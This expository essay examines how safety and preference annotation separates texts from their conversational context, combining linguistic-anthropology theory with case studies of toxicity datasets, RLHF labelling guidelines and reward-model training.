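# How Preference and Safety Annotation Removes Context from Human Judgments

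## How human judgments become labels

Annotation is the work of attaching labels to pieces of text so that engineers can train or test AI systems on them. Software that hides insulting comments under a news story depends on it, and so does a chatbot that refuses to explain how to poison someone. In both cases, people read thousands of examples and recorded a judgment about each one. These people are called annotators, though papers also call them raters, labellers or crowdworkers. An item is the text that an annotator judges, and the guideline is the set of written instructions that explains what each label means and how to choose one.

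A safety label is a judgment of whether a text is toxic, hateful, harmful or unsafe. "Toxic" has a fairly settled definition in this field, which *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) repeats: a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make you leave a discussion". A preference label is a judgment that one AI answer to a request is better than another.

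Annotation loses context at two points. First, annotators usually see a text without knowing who produced it, for whom, in reply to what, in what situation or for what purpose. Later, the people who assemble the dataset store each label without the annotator's circumstances, such as where they live, what they have been through, how they understood the text and whether they hesitated. Either loss can happen without the other. A project can show its annotators a whole conversation and then discard everything about the annotators, or it can keep careful records of its annotators but show them only single sentences. Critics of current practice argue that each loss changes what the labels mean.

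### From a conversation to an item

In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) give an example of a harmless joke between two Twitter users. The first user tweeted that on their next phone call they would ask why nobody had answered an email, and whether the people at the other end were handling it or ignoring it, with a swear word before each verb. The tweet ended, "Wish me luck." The second user, playing the person who picks up the phone, replied, "I'm fucking hanging up now," and then "\*click\*". Menini and colleagues point out that someone who saw only the reply might think its writer was aggressively ending a real call.

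Menini and colleagues took the reply from an older dataset, which Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) built and described in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*. For eleven days in the spring of 2017, Founta's team recorded the sample that Twitter offered to developers, about 1% of all traffic, and collected 32 million tweets. They removed spam, tweets in other languages, tweets with hardly any text and retweets that added nothing new. They kept the rest as individual messages. At this step the hang-up reply lost the tweet it answers and any sign of whether the two users know each other, how they normally talk, and what the first user wrote back.

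Only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the label, so a random sample would have contained few of them. Founta and colleagues therefore added a second group, about one tweet in eight, selected by a program. These tweets had been scored as strongly negative in mood by an automatic tool and contained at least one word from a list of offensive terms. The hang-up reply could have come from either group, but a swear word can be the reason a text reaches annotators. The practice continues in *TWGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety filter for local language use, which reports that two automatic moderation tools scored the texts before people labelled a selection.

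Around 2020, annotators normally labeled single messages for safety. Pavlopoulos and colleagues listed ten public datasets of toxic language that year, and the annotators of seven of them had worked without any context.

Items for preference labels, by contrast, include the user's request, because a chatbot's answer makes little sense without it. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took requests from two large collections of real conversations with chatbots and had two different models, out of a pool of 17, answer each request. Annotators saw an average of 3.5 turns of earlier conversation, with a limit of 2,000 words. But to avoid using text from ChatGPT, the team replaced the chatbot's earlier turns with new ones from other models, and annotators saw only the replacements. A follow-up question from the original user may therefore appear below an answer that the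 user never read. Annotators also weren't told who the user was or why they were asking, unless the user had mentioned it in the conversation.

### What the annotator sees and records

Founta and colleagues recruited workers through CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The starting rate was five cents for a batch of ten tweets. Before beginning, each worker had to confirm that they had read a definition of every label. They then read a tweet and chose one of four labels: abusive, hateful, normal or spam.

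That list originally had seven labels, and "cyberbullying" was among those that Founta and colleagues dropped after trial rounds. They dropped it because workers hardly ever chose it and because bullying is by definition repeated, which a worker cannot see in a single tweet. Showing workers single tweets had in effect limited which judgments they could make.

Safety labelling of AI answers follows the same procedure but shows annotators more. The three experts in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) saw only the request, the whole dialogue, the model's answer and a specification of the relevant kind of harm. They could therefore read the conversation but didn't know who the user was. In preference labelling, annotators see two answers side by side. Wang and colleagues' annotators rated each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or marked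 both answers invalid. They also had to justify the choice in one or two sentences, which is more explanation than most safety labels include.

A choice from a short list doesn't record the reasoning behind it. Suppose one worker marks the hang-up reply as abusive because they imagine a real, frightened person on the phone, and another does so because they object to swearing in public on any occasion. Their votes are identical in the dataset.

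Menini and colleagues later had the reply labeled twice more on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Three workers judged it with the preceding tweets in view and three judged it alone, all choosing only between abusive and not abusive. This design makes it possible to measure how leaving out the preceding tweets affects labels.

### From several votes to one label

Because people judge differently, projects usually ask several annotators about each item and combine their answers into one label. This is called aggregation, and its simplest form is a majority vote. In an invented example, five annotators judge the comment "Nobody asked you" under a cookery video. Two consider it a nasty put-down and vote "toxic". A third finds it mild but also votes "toxic" because they think the guideline's wording covers it. The fourth votes "not toxic" because they assume two friends are teasing each other.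 The fifth cannot tell, so they give the writer the benefit of the doubt and also vote "not toxic". The vote is three to two, and the dataset gains one line with the comment and the label "toxic", the same line a unanimous vote would have produced.

Agreement measures how often annotators give the same label. Five people form ten pairs. In the invented case the three "toxic" voters make three matching pairs and the other two make one, so four pairs in ten agree, or 40%. Raw percentages flatter annotators, though, because people who tossed coins between two labels would still match half the time. Researchers therefore correct for chance, with measures such as kappa or alpha:

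kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When workers in Menini and colleagues' study judged all 8,018 tweets with the earlier tweets in view, 85.6% of their labels agreed. With chance agreement set at one half, kappa is (0.856 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.712, which matches the published 0.713 apart from rounding. This version of kappa treats both labels as equally likely, whereas other versions estimate chance agreement from how often annotators used each label. If most labels are "not abusive", chance agreement is higher, and the same 85.6% yields a lower kappa under those versions.

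Filtering can also raise agreement figures. Wang and colleagues collect three to five judgments per pair of answers and keep the three that lie closest together. If even those three are more than two points apart, they delete the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that an annotator missed something important. Otherwise, they average the three. They report a kappa of 0.89, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and credit it partly to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. That figure covers only the judgments they kept, and agreement before filtering was presumably lower.

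Other projects treat disagreement differently. *Beyond Binary Labels* uses the majority label as its "gold standard", the answer it scores everything else against, though all three of its experts agreed on 97.88% of cases. The annotators in *TWGuard* discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus. *DT-Guard* (2026), another safety filter, gives two-to-one splits their own label, "Borderline", so the training data keeps some record of the disagreement.

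Majority voting removes the minority's view of an item, and the stored dataset can then leave out who the annotators were. For the dataset with the hang-up reply, Founta and colleagues had asked their workers about gender, age, income, education and nationality. Almost half (48%) came from Venezuela and about a tenth from the United States, and more than half reported an income below €10,000 a year. The public files attach none of this to the labels. Each row of the main file contains the text of a tweet, its majority label and the number of annotators who voted with the majority, according to *Public Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2020). That number separates a close vote from a clear one, but nobody can learn from the row whether the dissenters were, say, the only native speakers of English.

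The same release also makes it impossible to recover the conversation around each tweet. To comply with Twitter's terms, the team shuffled the texts so that no one can match them to the tweets' identification numbers. Menini and colleagues had those numbers and used them to request the surrounding threads from Twitter in August and September 2019. They could still retrieve only 49,448 of 99,800 tweets, and only 8,018 of these came with an earlier tweet.

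### What the labels train

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. During training, the classifier makes a prediction about an item, and the training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that the next prediction is closer to the label. Menini and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, on 80% of their tweets and used the rest for tuning and testing. In the version that works on single tweets, BERT receives the words of the hang-up reply and the label, but not the joke. From thousands of such pairs, it learns which words go with "abusive". It cannot treat a label as doubtful, because training judges each prediction against the label.

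Safety filters, or guardrails, apply the same method to chatbots. They check the user's request, the model's answer, or both, and the operator can block whatever they mark as unsafe.

Preference labels train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score. It is trained to score the answer that annotators preferred above the other one. Wang and colleagues leave ties out of this training by dropping every pair whose average rounds to zero. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the full procedure in three steps. Engineers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect preference labels and train the reward model on them. Finally, they generate many answers with the language model, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. This last step uses the reward model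 in place of direct human judgment, applying what it learned from the annotators' labels to requests that none of them saw.

### Where the labels come from in 2026

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. News publishers ran it on their comment sections, while researchers used it to measure online abuse, remove toxic text from language models' training data, and evaluate the finished models. According to the review, Perspective scores a short text without its sender, target or conversation, and Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

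Companies still pay people for both kinds of label. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as work the company obtains through outside labour platforms. But training on preferences is now one part of a longer process. Lambert places it beside training on example answers and on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

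Many labels now come from model judges, language models that label or score text in place of a person. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) says they are widely used to test model safety and to build safety datasets, and gives cost, scale and consistency as their advantages over human annotators. Their share of the work varies. For *GLiGuard* (2026), people had already marked texts as safe or unsafe, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then sorted the unsafe ones into 14 types of harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that learns to detect the word at which an answer turns unsafe. A word gets that label only if a model judge confirms the result of an earlier automatic test. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), one stage produces labels with reasons and a second stage checks them. *DT-Guard* also relies on language models to label its training set of about 812,000 samples.

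In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) create preference labels without human annotators. One model scores each answer for safety, another scores it for helpfulness, and a program uses the differences in scores to form pairs of better and worse answers.

A model judge usually receives the same kind of item as a human annotator. In *GLiGuard*, GPT-4.1 received the text and its existing safety label, so it also lacked any context that had been removed earlier. Researchers still use human labels to evaluate the judges. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* supports its choice of judge by citing earlier work in which such models agreed with people about 80% of the time.

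## The theoretical argument that labelling separates words from their situation

Linguistic anthropologists, who study language as part of social life, were arguing about what happens to words outside their setting decades before anyone labelled tweets. The question mattered to their work because they analysed written versions of the stories, songs and spells they recorded. By the late 1970s many of them were objecting that a written tale leaves out the exchange between teller and audience. Critics of context-free labels take most of their vocabulary from that debate, and some of their evidence from a sociologist who watched research assistants turn documents into data.

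### How talk becomes a text

In *Poetics and Performance as Critical Perspectives on Language and Social Life*, Bauman and Briggs (1990) ask why people find it so easy to lift words out of spoken performances, even though their colleagues had shown at length that these performances depend on their settings. Their answer begins with entextualization, "the process of rendering discourse extractable", which means turning a stretch of talk into a unit with clear boundaries that someone can use elsewhere. Speakers often do part of this work themselves. A proverb, for example, has a clear beginning and end and a memorable pattern, so it is easier to repeat elsewhere than half a sentence from the middle of a chat.

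Decontextualization means taking text out of its setting. It always involves recontextualization, which means placing the text in a new setting. Bauman and Briggs treat the two as aspects of one process. They give the example of Melaquías Romero, who told a treasure tale popular in northern New Mexico. One scene in it was a conversation between a sheepherder and his boss. The boss had repeated the conversation to another sheepherder, who told two friends, who told Romero.

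When a text is moved to a new setting, Bauman and Briggs suggest examining how the person reusing it frames it (as a quotation, for instance), what form it takes, what purpose it serves, and what words like "I" and "here" now refer to. They also suggest examining the new setting itself and any translation into another language or medium. Several of these changed for the hang-up reply that Menini's team studied, although its wording stayed the same. On Twitter, the reply continued a joke and its "I" was an imaginary person answering a phone, but on the labelling screen it was an item for workers to sort and its "I" seemed to be the Twitter user.

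Silverstein and Urban (1996), in *Natural Histories of Discourse*, argue that people construct the line between passing talk and finished text. *Text and Social Action Group*, an account of the seminar that led to the book, describes the seminar's interest in how even "the same" discourse (quotation marks in the original) changes when people lift it from its context. For these anthropologists, the same words can be different texts in different contexts.

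Moving words from one setting to another also involves power. Bauman and Briggs call it "an act of control" and ask who has access to the words and whose reuse others accept as legitimate. They apply the point to their own profession, since anthropologists constantly move other people's words into articles. Dataset teams are in a similar position. The person who typed the hang-up reply had no say in whether strangers would rate it for abuse and no chance to explain the joke to them.

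### Saying and doing

*Texts, Entextualized and Artifactualized* (Silverstein, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of meaning that build up as people talk. One is what they have said, the information in their words. The other is what they have done by saying it, such as giving an order or apologising. In Silverstein's example, someone is at an office computer in the evening, when the cleaners come round. They hear a person walk in and, without looking up, mention that there is more trash under the table. The visitor freezes. The speaker turns, sees a colleague and apologises, explaining that they had taken the visitor for the janitor.

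The remark gave presumably true information about trash, but it was also an order, which became embarrassing because of who had come in. Silverstein explains the embarrassment with an earlier study by Susan Ervin-Tripp, who found that speakers of American English give orders as hints mainly to intimates or to people whose job is to do the task. The hint therefore carried an assumption about the visitor's job without mentioning jobs.

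This is an instance of indexicality, the way words point to features of the situation in which they are used. The simplest cases are "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on the speaker, place and time. An accent or a slur can also point to social facts, such as the speaker's group or relation to the hearer. Nakassis and Padoan, in their *Introduction* (2025) to a collection on theories of signs, trace the idea to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who wrote of a "real connection" between such a sign and its object. Someone who encounters the sign outside its situation can tell that it points to something but may guess wrongly what that is. Slurs that members of a group use among themselves are the standard example in work on toxicity, and researchers have since tested this example by telling annotators who is speaking.

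Silverstein distinguishes the text, which people build up between them, from the "text-artifact", the written or printed object that other people read. Whoever makes a transcript chooses what goes into it, and readers of print tend to look for subject matter first. He demonstrates this with an interview from Philadelphia in the 1970s. A graduate student, Deborah Schiffrin, asked a young woman to recall a time when she had felt in danger, mainly because the research team wanted a sample of her natural pronunciation. The woman described sitting with friends outside a factory near Allentown in a car that would not start, until a stranger got in to fix it.

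Printed as an ordinary paragraph, her answer reads like a report of an incident. Silverstein rearranged it on the page to show the shifts in tense. The speaker gives the background in the past tense and the frightening events in the present: the whistle goes, the workers come towards the car, the man opens the door. The new layout makes it easier to see that she was drawing her listener into the fear, as people do when they tell ghost stories.

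The example only partly supports the critics of annotation. The usual printed form hid what the woman was doing, but Silverstein recovered much of it from her words, with some help from knowing that both speakers were Philadelphians and what Philadelphians think of Allentown. Words contain clues to their situation that a reader with training and time can use. Founta's workers were paid by the batch, so they had little reason to spend that time.

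### Who is speaking

The sociologist Erving Goffman thought that the word "speaker" covers three roles. In *Forms of Talk* (Goffman, 1981), he calls the person who produces the sounds the animator. The author is whoever chose the sentiments and the wording, and the principal is whoever the words commit to a position. In everyday talk, one person usually fills all three roles. Someone who reads a deposition aloud is only its animator and may not believe it. When a simultaneous interpreter voices a speech, the principal is the original speaker, and the author may be a third person.

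Quotation divides the speaker's roles in ordinary conversation too. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story in which a woman called Ann repeats something her husband Don had said. Ann speaks the phrase, but Don is its author, and the story presents him as responsible for it. Goffman used these roles to analyse footing, a speaker's changing stance towards their own words. In *Reframing Footing* (2022), Sidnell complains that Goffman applied the term to an "almost bewildering range" of phenomena, and treats the division of the speaker as its core. The argument about labels relies only on this division.

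Suppose someone posts, "Go back where you came from, and nobody on the bus even looked up." The poster animated the insult, but another passenger was its author and principal. An annotator who reads quickly may label the post hateful, and the label will then count against the person who was insulted. Workers using Founta's four categories could not record whose insult it was. The writer of the hang-up reply, by contrast, composed the words, but on behalf of an invented character, and the words committed nobody to ending a call.

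Silverstein notes that a transcriber addresses the people who read a transcript, while those readers overhear the original speakers. Likewise, an annotator receives the item from the dataset team and overhears the people who wrote it. Goffman warns that words can be hard to understand outside the activity they belong to. He imagines a tape of two mechanics repairing a car, on which one gives an instruction and a clank follows. Even a listener who knows cars might understand very little of it. For messages sent during a video game, the useful context may be the match on the screen, and showing annotators the previous ten messages would not supply it.

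### Interviews and coding sheets

Social scientists have long had a similar difficulty with interviews. *Learning How to Ask* (Briggs 1986), by Bauman's later co-author, cites an estimate that 90% of social science investigations use interview data. Briggs argues that the standard techniques rest on misunderstandings of what an interview is and what kind of data it yields. An answer is a turn in a conversation with a stranger, and it depends partly on what the respondent thinks the stranger wants, but researchers tend to treat it simply as a fact they have collected. The foreword to *Learning How to Ask* adds that researchers seldom report their interviewing errors, and that the method imposes one set of conversational norms on people who may have others.

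Bauman and Briggs describe how the folklorist Américo Paredes found the ethnographic literature on Mexican Americans in Texas full of mistakes. The mistakes arose because researchers had asked people for facts and assumed the answers were sincere, when some people had been joking or playing up to the researchers' stereotypes.

A labelling task resembles a very short interview with a fixed list of answers. The requester tells workers that the job is about abuse, defines the term, and then asks whether a message is abusive. This may lead a worker to notice rudeness they would have scrolled past at home. If the dataset stores the answer without the question, later users cannot allow for that effect.

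Harold Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods people use to make sense of what others do. He ran into the problem while trying to do conventional research on how an outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. Two graduate students read 1,582 case folders, in which the clinic's staff had described their own work, and filled in a coding sheet for each. His team made the usual check of how often the two students agreed.

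Garfinkel (1967), in *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, then made the check itself a study of how the students got from a folder to a code. However detailed the instructions were, the students had to use what they knew of how the clinic worked to decide what a note in the folder was really about. But the coding was meant to show how the clinic worked, so the results partly depended on the knowledge they were supposed to produce.

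The students also relied on considerations that Garfinkel labels "et cetera", "unless" and "let it pass", and on *factum valet*, an old legal maxim by which an act that breaks a rule counts as valid once someone has done it. Garfinkel thought that coders could not apply the rules without such improvising, which most researchers would see as sloppiness and try to prevent with stricter rules. When the team tried to suppress it while keeping the instructions clear, the students became confused. He compares wanting to code without improvising to wanting to remove a building's walls to see better what holds up the roof. Lehn (2017), in *Ethnomethodology*, draws the general lesson that rules are too generic to settle concrete cases.

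Garfinkel's finding affects how to read agreement figures, because the students' agreement on the codes did not show how each had reached them. Elsewhere in the book, he had students write what people said in a conversation on the left of a page and what those people understood by it on the right. He uses the exercise to argue that a common understanding cannot consist of a measurable amount of shared agreement, which is a stronger claim than the clinic study supports. Kappa does measure agreement, but two annotators can agree because they share a false assumption.

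### Beliefs about language in abuse detection

Castelle's *The Linguistic Ideologies of Deep Abusive Language Classification* (2018) applies these ideas to AI systems. "Language ideology" is a neutral term here for a set of beliefs about what language is and how it works. Castelle finds several in research on abuse detection. One is the belief that words have stable meanings and that people use them mainly to pass on information. Another is that using words is a form of action, which makes slurs easy to recognise as harmful. Castelle quotes the anthropologist Jane Hill, who argues that these two beliefs together make stereotypes and slurs stand out as racist while less obvious racist talk goes unnoticed.

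The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished saying words from the act a speaker performs in saying them, such as making a threat, and from the effect on the hearer. Castelle objects that a system whose input is isolated text deals only with the first of these, even if the researchers know their data came from a richer setting. The field's standard contest, in which teams compete to predict the labels of isolated comments, is also built on the assumption that comments can be labelled from their words alone.

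Castelle tested the charge with two types of neural network common at the time, trained on comments from several websites. On Wikipedia discussion pages, the better network found 76% of the offensive comments and was right about 83% of the comments it classed as offensive. On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, the figures were 22% and 59%. Annotators had labelled the Wikipedia comments one at a time, without seeing the surrounding discussion. The Stack Overflow labels came from the site's users, who had flagged comments as rude or offensive while reading the exchange.

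Castelle sampled 100 of the flagged comments that the networks had missed and gave them to three raters. At least two raters agreed that a comment was offensive in only 11 cases. The rest included a request to post code instead of screenshots, a correction of somebody's grammar, and an apparent compliment about deserving unlimited upvotes. Each of these could plausibly have been a sneer in its original thread.

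It also isn't certain that every flagged comment that looked harmless was offensive in context. Users missed some offensive comments: both networks picked out 23 that no user had flagged, and Castelle judged most of these plainly offensive. People who overlook real insults may also flag harmless remarks, by mistake or out of spite. The raters saw the comments without their threads, and Castelle did not report a second round with the threads included, which would have separated offence that depends on context from careless flagging.

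The good Wikipedia result can also be read in two ways. Most of those missed comments had odd spellings, which suggests that the offence was largely in the words. But the annotators and the network both saw the comments in isolation, so the score measures how well the network predicts such annotators, not whether they were right about the discussions. A later survey by Balayn and colleagues found similar mismatches across the field between how harmful language depends on context and how computer scientists model it.

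### The argument in five premises

Taken together, these authors supply an argument with five premises:

1. People judge acts, not strings of words.
2. The item shows the annotator only the words.
3. Annotators supply the missing situation themselves.
4. The dataset does not record what they supplied.
5. The people who use the dataset treat the label as a property of the text.

If all five hold, some labels describe an event that an annotator only imagined, and nobody can tell from the data which ones.

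The premise that people judge acts rather than words rests partly on what "abusive" and "toxic" mean. A toxic comment is usually defined as one likely to make someone leave a discussion, and that effect depends on who is taking part. The office remark about trash, for example, can be routine to one hearer and insulting to another. But the premise is not true of every judgment, because people also object to certain words as words, as parents do when they ban swearing at dinner. How often a judgment changes with the situation is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between kinds of text.

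Anyone can check the premise that labelling separates words from their situation by looking at what the labelling screen shows. The premise holds for most of the toxicity datasets that Pavlopoulos's team reviewed. It fits preference labelling less well, because annotators at least see the user's request. Words also reveal something about their situation, so it is more accurate to say that annotators have less information than the participants had. That is enough for the argument, provided the missing information matters to the judgment.

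Theory alone cannot establish that annotators fill in the missing situation, because that is a claim about psychology. Garfinkel's students did fill gaps, but they were sociologists working through thick folders about a place they knew. Castelle thinks it likely that raters sometimes imagine a context for an isolated comment, but did not measure how often. A hurried worker might instead see a swear word and click "abusive" without imagining anything. That label would record a reaction to vocabulary rather than a judgment of what the writer had done, so the critics' conclusion would survive in a different form. The remedy might differ, however, since slower and better-paid work could help a hurried annotator but would not tell a careful one who the speaker was. Researchers can find out which happens by asking annotators what they had in mind, or by changing the situation and checking whether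 the labels change.

Readers can check whether a dataset records the annotators' assumptions by opening its files. Founta's public file does not record them. The short justifications that Wang's annotators wrote may reveal whom they pictured as the user, though nobody had asked them to say. Asking would take little effort, but Briggs's work on interviews suggests that it would also change the task, because annotators who must describe the situation they have in mind may start to imagine one when they otherwise would not.

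People can change how they treat a label once it has been assigned. A careful researcher can describe it as the verdict of three paid workers who saw only the message. But training discards that description, and a classifier whose only input is text must give identical texts the same score, whoever wrote them.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that every record leaves things out. A transcript omits most of what happened in the room, and a map that left out nothing would be useless. The anthropologists Bauman and Briggs make this point about their own field, observing that attempts to list every part of a performance's context have no natural end and can become "an infinite regress". If nobody can supply the whole context, it seems unfair to blame annotation projects for failing to do so.

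This answers the demand for complete context, which few critics make, but not the narrower complaint that a particular omission changes a particular judgment. The time of day rarely affects whether a tweet is abusive, but the tweet it replies to may. Bauman and Briggs also suggest a way to avoid the regress. Following John Gumperz and Jenny Cook-Gumperz, they recommend watching for the cues participants use to show one another which parts of the setting matter. In the hang-up reply, for example, the writer uses the final "\*click\*" to show the other user that they are playing a part. A project could use such cues to decide which items need context, instead of attaching a fixed amount to every item.

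Defenders of current practice can also draw an objection from the theory itself. Nakassis and Padoan state that every entextualization is also a contextualization, meaning that lifting a text out of one setting always places it in another. If so, annotators never see words without a context. They see them on a labelling screen, under a definition and among other items, while being paid, so it is imprecise to say that annotation "removes" context.

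The critics should accept this correction, since it makes their case more precise. Annotation replaces one context with another that has its own effects. Someone who sees a swear word on a friend's page reads it in light of years of friendship, while an annotator sees it among other suspicious messages, next to a question about abuse. The objection would justify trusting the labels only if people made the same judgments in both settings, which has to be shown by comparing them.

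The next objection is that some texts are offensive in almost any setting. A call to exterminate an ethnic group, for example, is offensive whoever posted it. Castelle's Wikipedia results fit this view. Castelle also cites an earlier study by William Warner and Julia Hirschberg, who admitted that the comments they studied lacked context but argued that hate speech can still be recognized by its stereotyped phrases about social groups. For such texts, annotators who see only the words will nearly always be right, and giving them more to read would waste money.

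The objection is sound for those texts, and a fair version of the argument has to exempt them. But "almost" still leaves many exceptions. A historian quotes the call to exterminate, a witness repeats it in court, and the person who received it posts it to ask for help. In each case the animator is not the principal. The objection also doesn't address the opposite error, in which harmless-looking words do harm, as some of the flagged Stack Overflow comments may have done. The share of exempt texts depends on the collection. Founta's team deliberately added tweets with offensive words, which would bring in more open abuse and also more friends swearing at each other.

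The last objection concerns the purpose of the labels. If a classifier will see only text, training it on judgments of text alone seems right, because it cannot use information that it will never receive. This is the most practical of the objections, and a little notation helps to show where it holds. Let *x* be a text and *c* a situation in which people use it. Let y(x, c) be 1 if people who knew the situation would call the text abusive, and 0 if they would not. A classifier that receives only *x* has to give one score for all the situations. The score with the smallest average squared error is the share of uses that are abusive:

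s(x) = Σ P(c | x) · y(x, c)

Here P(c | x) is how often the text really occurs in situation *c*. Annotators who see only *x* do not know these frequencies. If they imagine a situation and judge it as an informed person would, the average of their votes is

v(x) = Σ Q(c | x) · y(x, c)

where Q(c | x) is how often they imagine situation *c*. The objection succeeds when the annotators' guesses match reality, so that Q equals P. It can fail badly when they don't. Suppose that people use some rude phrase 100 times, 90 times as a joke between friends and 10 times in anger. The correct score is 0.10. If 60% of annotators picture a quarrel between strangers, the average vote is 0.60 and the majority label is "abusive". A filter that follows the label hides 90 jokes to stop 10 attacks.

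Annotators who saw each of the 100 uses in its setting would call 10 abusive, and a text-only classifier trained on their labels would learn a score near 0.10. The classifier's lack of context is therefore no reason to withhold context from annotators. Showing it to them does mean the team needs more examples to estimate the share of abusive uses, because identical texts now receive different labels. The team could also give the classifier more context. Castelle points out that neural networks might be able to model context, but that the available datasets did not provide it. A platform that holds the whole thread could supply it to both the annotator and the classifier, though context that users state about themselves may be false.

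The objection holds fully when the rule is about the words themselves. A newspaper may ban certain terms from its comment section, regardless of who writes them or why. Readers may find the rule too blunt, but an annotator can apply it from the text alone.

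## What labelling guidelines say and how workers apply them

Most labelling projects want judgments that are harder to make from the words alone than a check against a newspaper's list of banned words. Annotators may have to decide, for example, whether a comment is hateful or whether an answer would have helped the person who asked. The projects' published instructions show what annotators were told to do when facts were missing, and interviews and fieldwork give some idea of what they do in practice.

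### Toxicity guidelines and the missing discussion

The usual definition of a toxic comment, one "likely to make you leave a discussion", assumes that the annotator is taking part in a discussion. An annotator who sees a single comment has to imagine the discussion before deciding whether they would leave. It is also unclear whether "you" means the annotator personally, who may enjoy arguing, or an ordinary participant.

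OpenAI used a shorter version when it tested InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) define toxicity only as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable text". This suited the task because annotators saw the start of a sentence and several AI-written continuations, not a discussion that someone might leave. They scored toxicity from 0 to 2. A score of 1 could mean that the annotator found the text slightly toxic, or that it "could be considered toxic by some people", so the scores don't distinguish annotators' own reactions from their guesses about other people's.

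The same OpenAI instructions set a scale of 0 to 2 for how naturally a text continued the sentence, but mistakenly explained what scores of 1, 4 and 7 meant. Annotators must have settled on a way to read the scale, perhaps with help from the researchers, who did amend instructions that turned out to be confusing. Garfinkel's students filled gaps in their coding instructions in much the same way.

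Pavlopoulos and colleagues list ten datasets, and annotators had no context for seven of them. Those seven include the two largest English datasets, with about two million comments from the commenting service Civil Comments and 223,549 from Wikipedia. The amount of context varied in the other three. Professional moderators who were following whole threads labelled 1.6 million comments on the Greek site Gazzetta. Annotators of 31,633 comments from Al Jazeera's website saw the title of the news article but none of the earlier comments. Annotators of 1,528 comments from Fox News saw both the title and the earlier comments, but the comments came from only ten threads, and most had a single annotator.

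Roughly two in five comments across the datasets were labelled with some context, and nearly all of these comments were Greek. The annotators saw the conversation, but nobody could train a classifier on it because the teams removed it from the public data. The Gazzetta release left out the threads and even the plain text of the comments, and the Fox News release did not show which comment answered which.

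More recent projects may give annotators much longer rules and still show them little of the conversation. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022. They told 36 annotators, three for each of eight languages and four countries, to follow extensive guidelines strictly and label the tweets hateful, offensive or neutral. A tweet was hateful if it promoted violence, or attacked, abused or threatened people because of a characteristic such as gender or race.

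The team later looked at tweets that annotators had labelled neutral but detection programs had wrongly scored as very hateful. Many only mentioned hate speech, such as a question about whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman, so the annotators could tell a quotation from an attack, at least where the wording made it clear. A substantial share were replies that might have been hateful, but the researchers could not tell without the context. The annotators had to choose a label anyway, since none of the three meant "cannot tell".

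### What preference annotators learn about the user

For InstructGPT's preference labels, OpenAI told annotators that each task came from "a user" and that a helpful answer followed the user's intention, which included answering the question the user "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". Annotators had to work out that intention from the request. They could not assume that "football" meant American football or that "the president" meant the US president, because the user could be anywhere.

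OpenAI also supplied a situation of its own for borderline cases, telling annotators to ask which answer they would rather get from "a customer assistant" who was trying to help them. The rating form had a box for answers that would be inappropriate for such an assistant. This standard works well for a request to summarise an article, but less well for one of the sample requests OpenAI wrote to resemble real ones, which sets up a chatbot called Marv who answers questions reluctantly and sarcastically. The user wants sarcasm from Marv, though it would be rude from a customer assistant.

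The order of priorities also changed during the project. While OpenAI was collecting training labels, annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The exception was when one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less safe, and the task did not involve something like therapy or a loan application. The same person could therefore prefer one answer during training and the other during evaluation without changing their mind about either. Anyone combining the two sets of labels would need to know which rule applied to each.

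OpenAI recorded some of this uncertainty. Annotators marked 7.9% of the requests used to train the reward model as ambiguous, and they marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test requests. These figures leave out requests that seemed clear but that annotators misunderstood, because annotators could not know to flag them.

Anthropic avoided the problem of the unknown user by having annotators write the requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how annotators chatted with a model, chose between two answers at each turn, and continued the conversation from the one they chose. The company largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though it told them that "lying isn't helpful". For a second dataset, annotators tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two.

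These annotators knew what they meant by a question and what they wanted from the answer, but they were asking as part of a paid job. A person who asks about chest pain because they need something to chat about may prefer a different answer from someone who has chest pain. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from a company that supplies annotators, has a similar design. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training procedure Lambert describes.) Mercor's annotators write a request about a topic from their own field, rank the answers on given criteria, and explain the ranking in detail.

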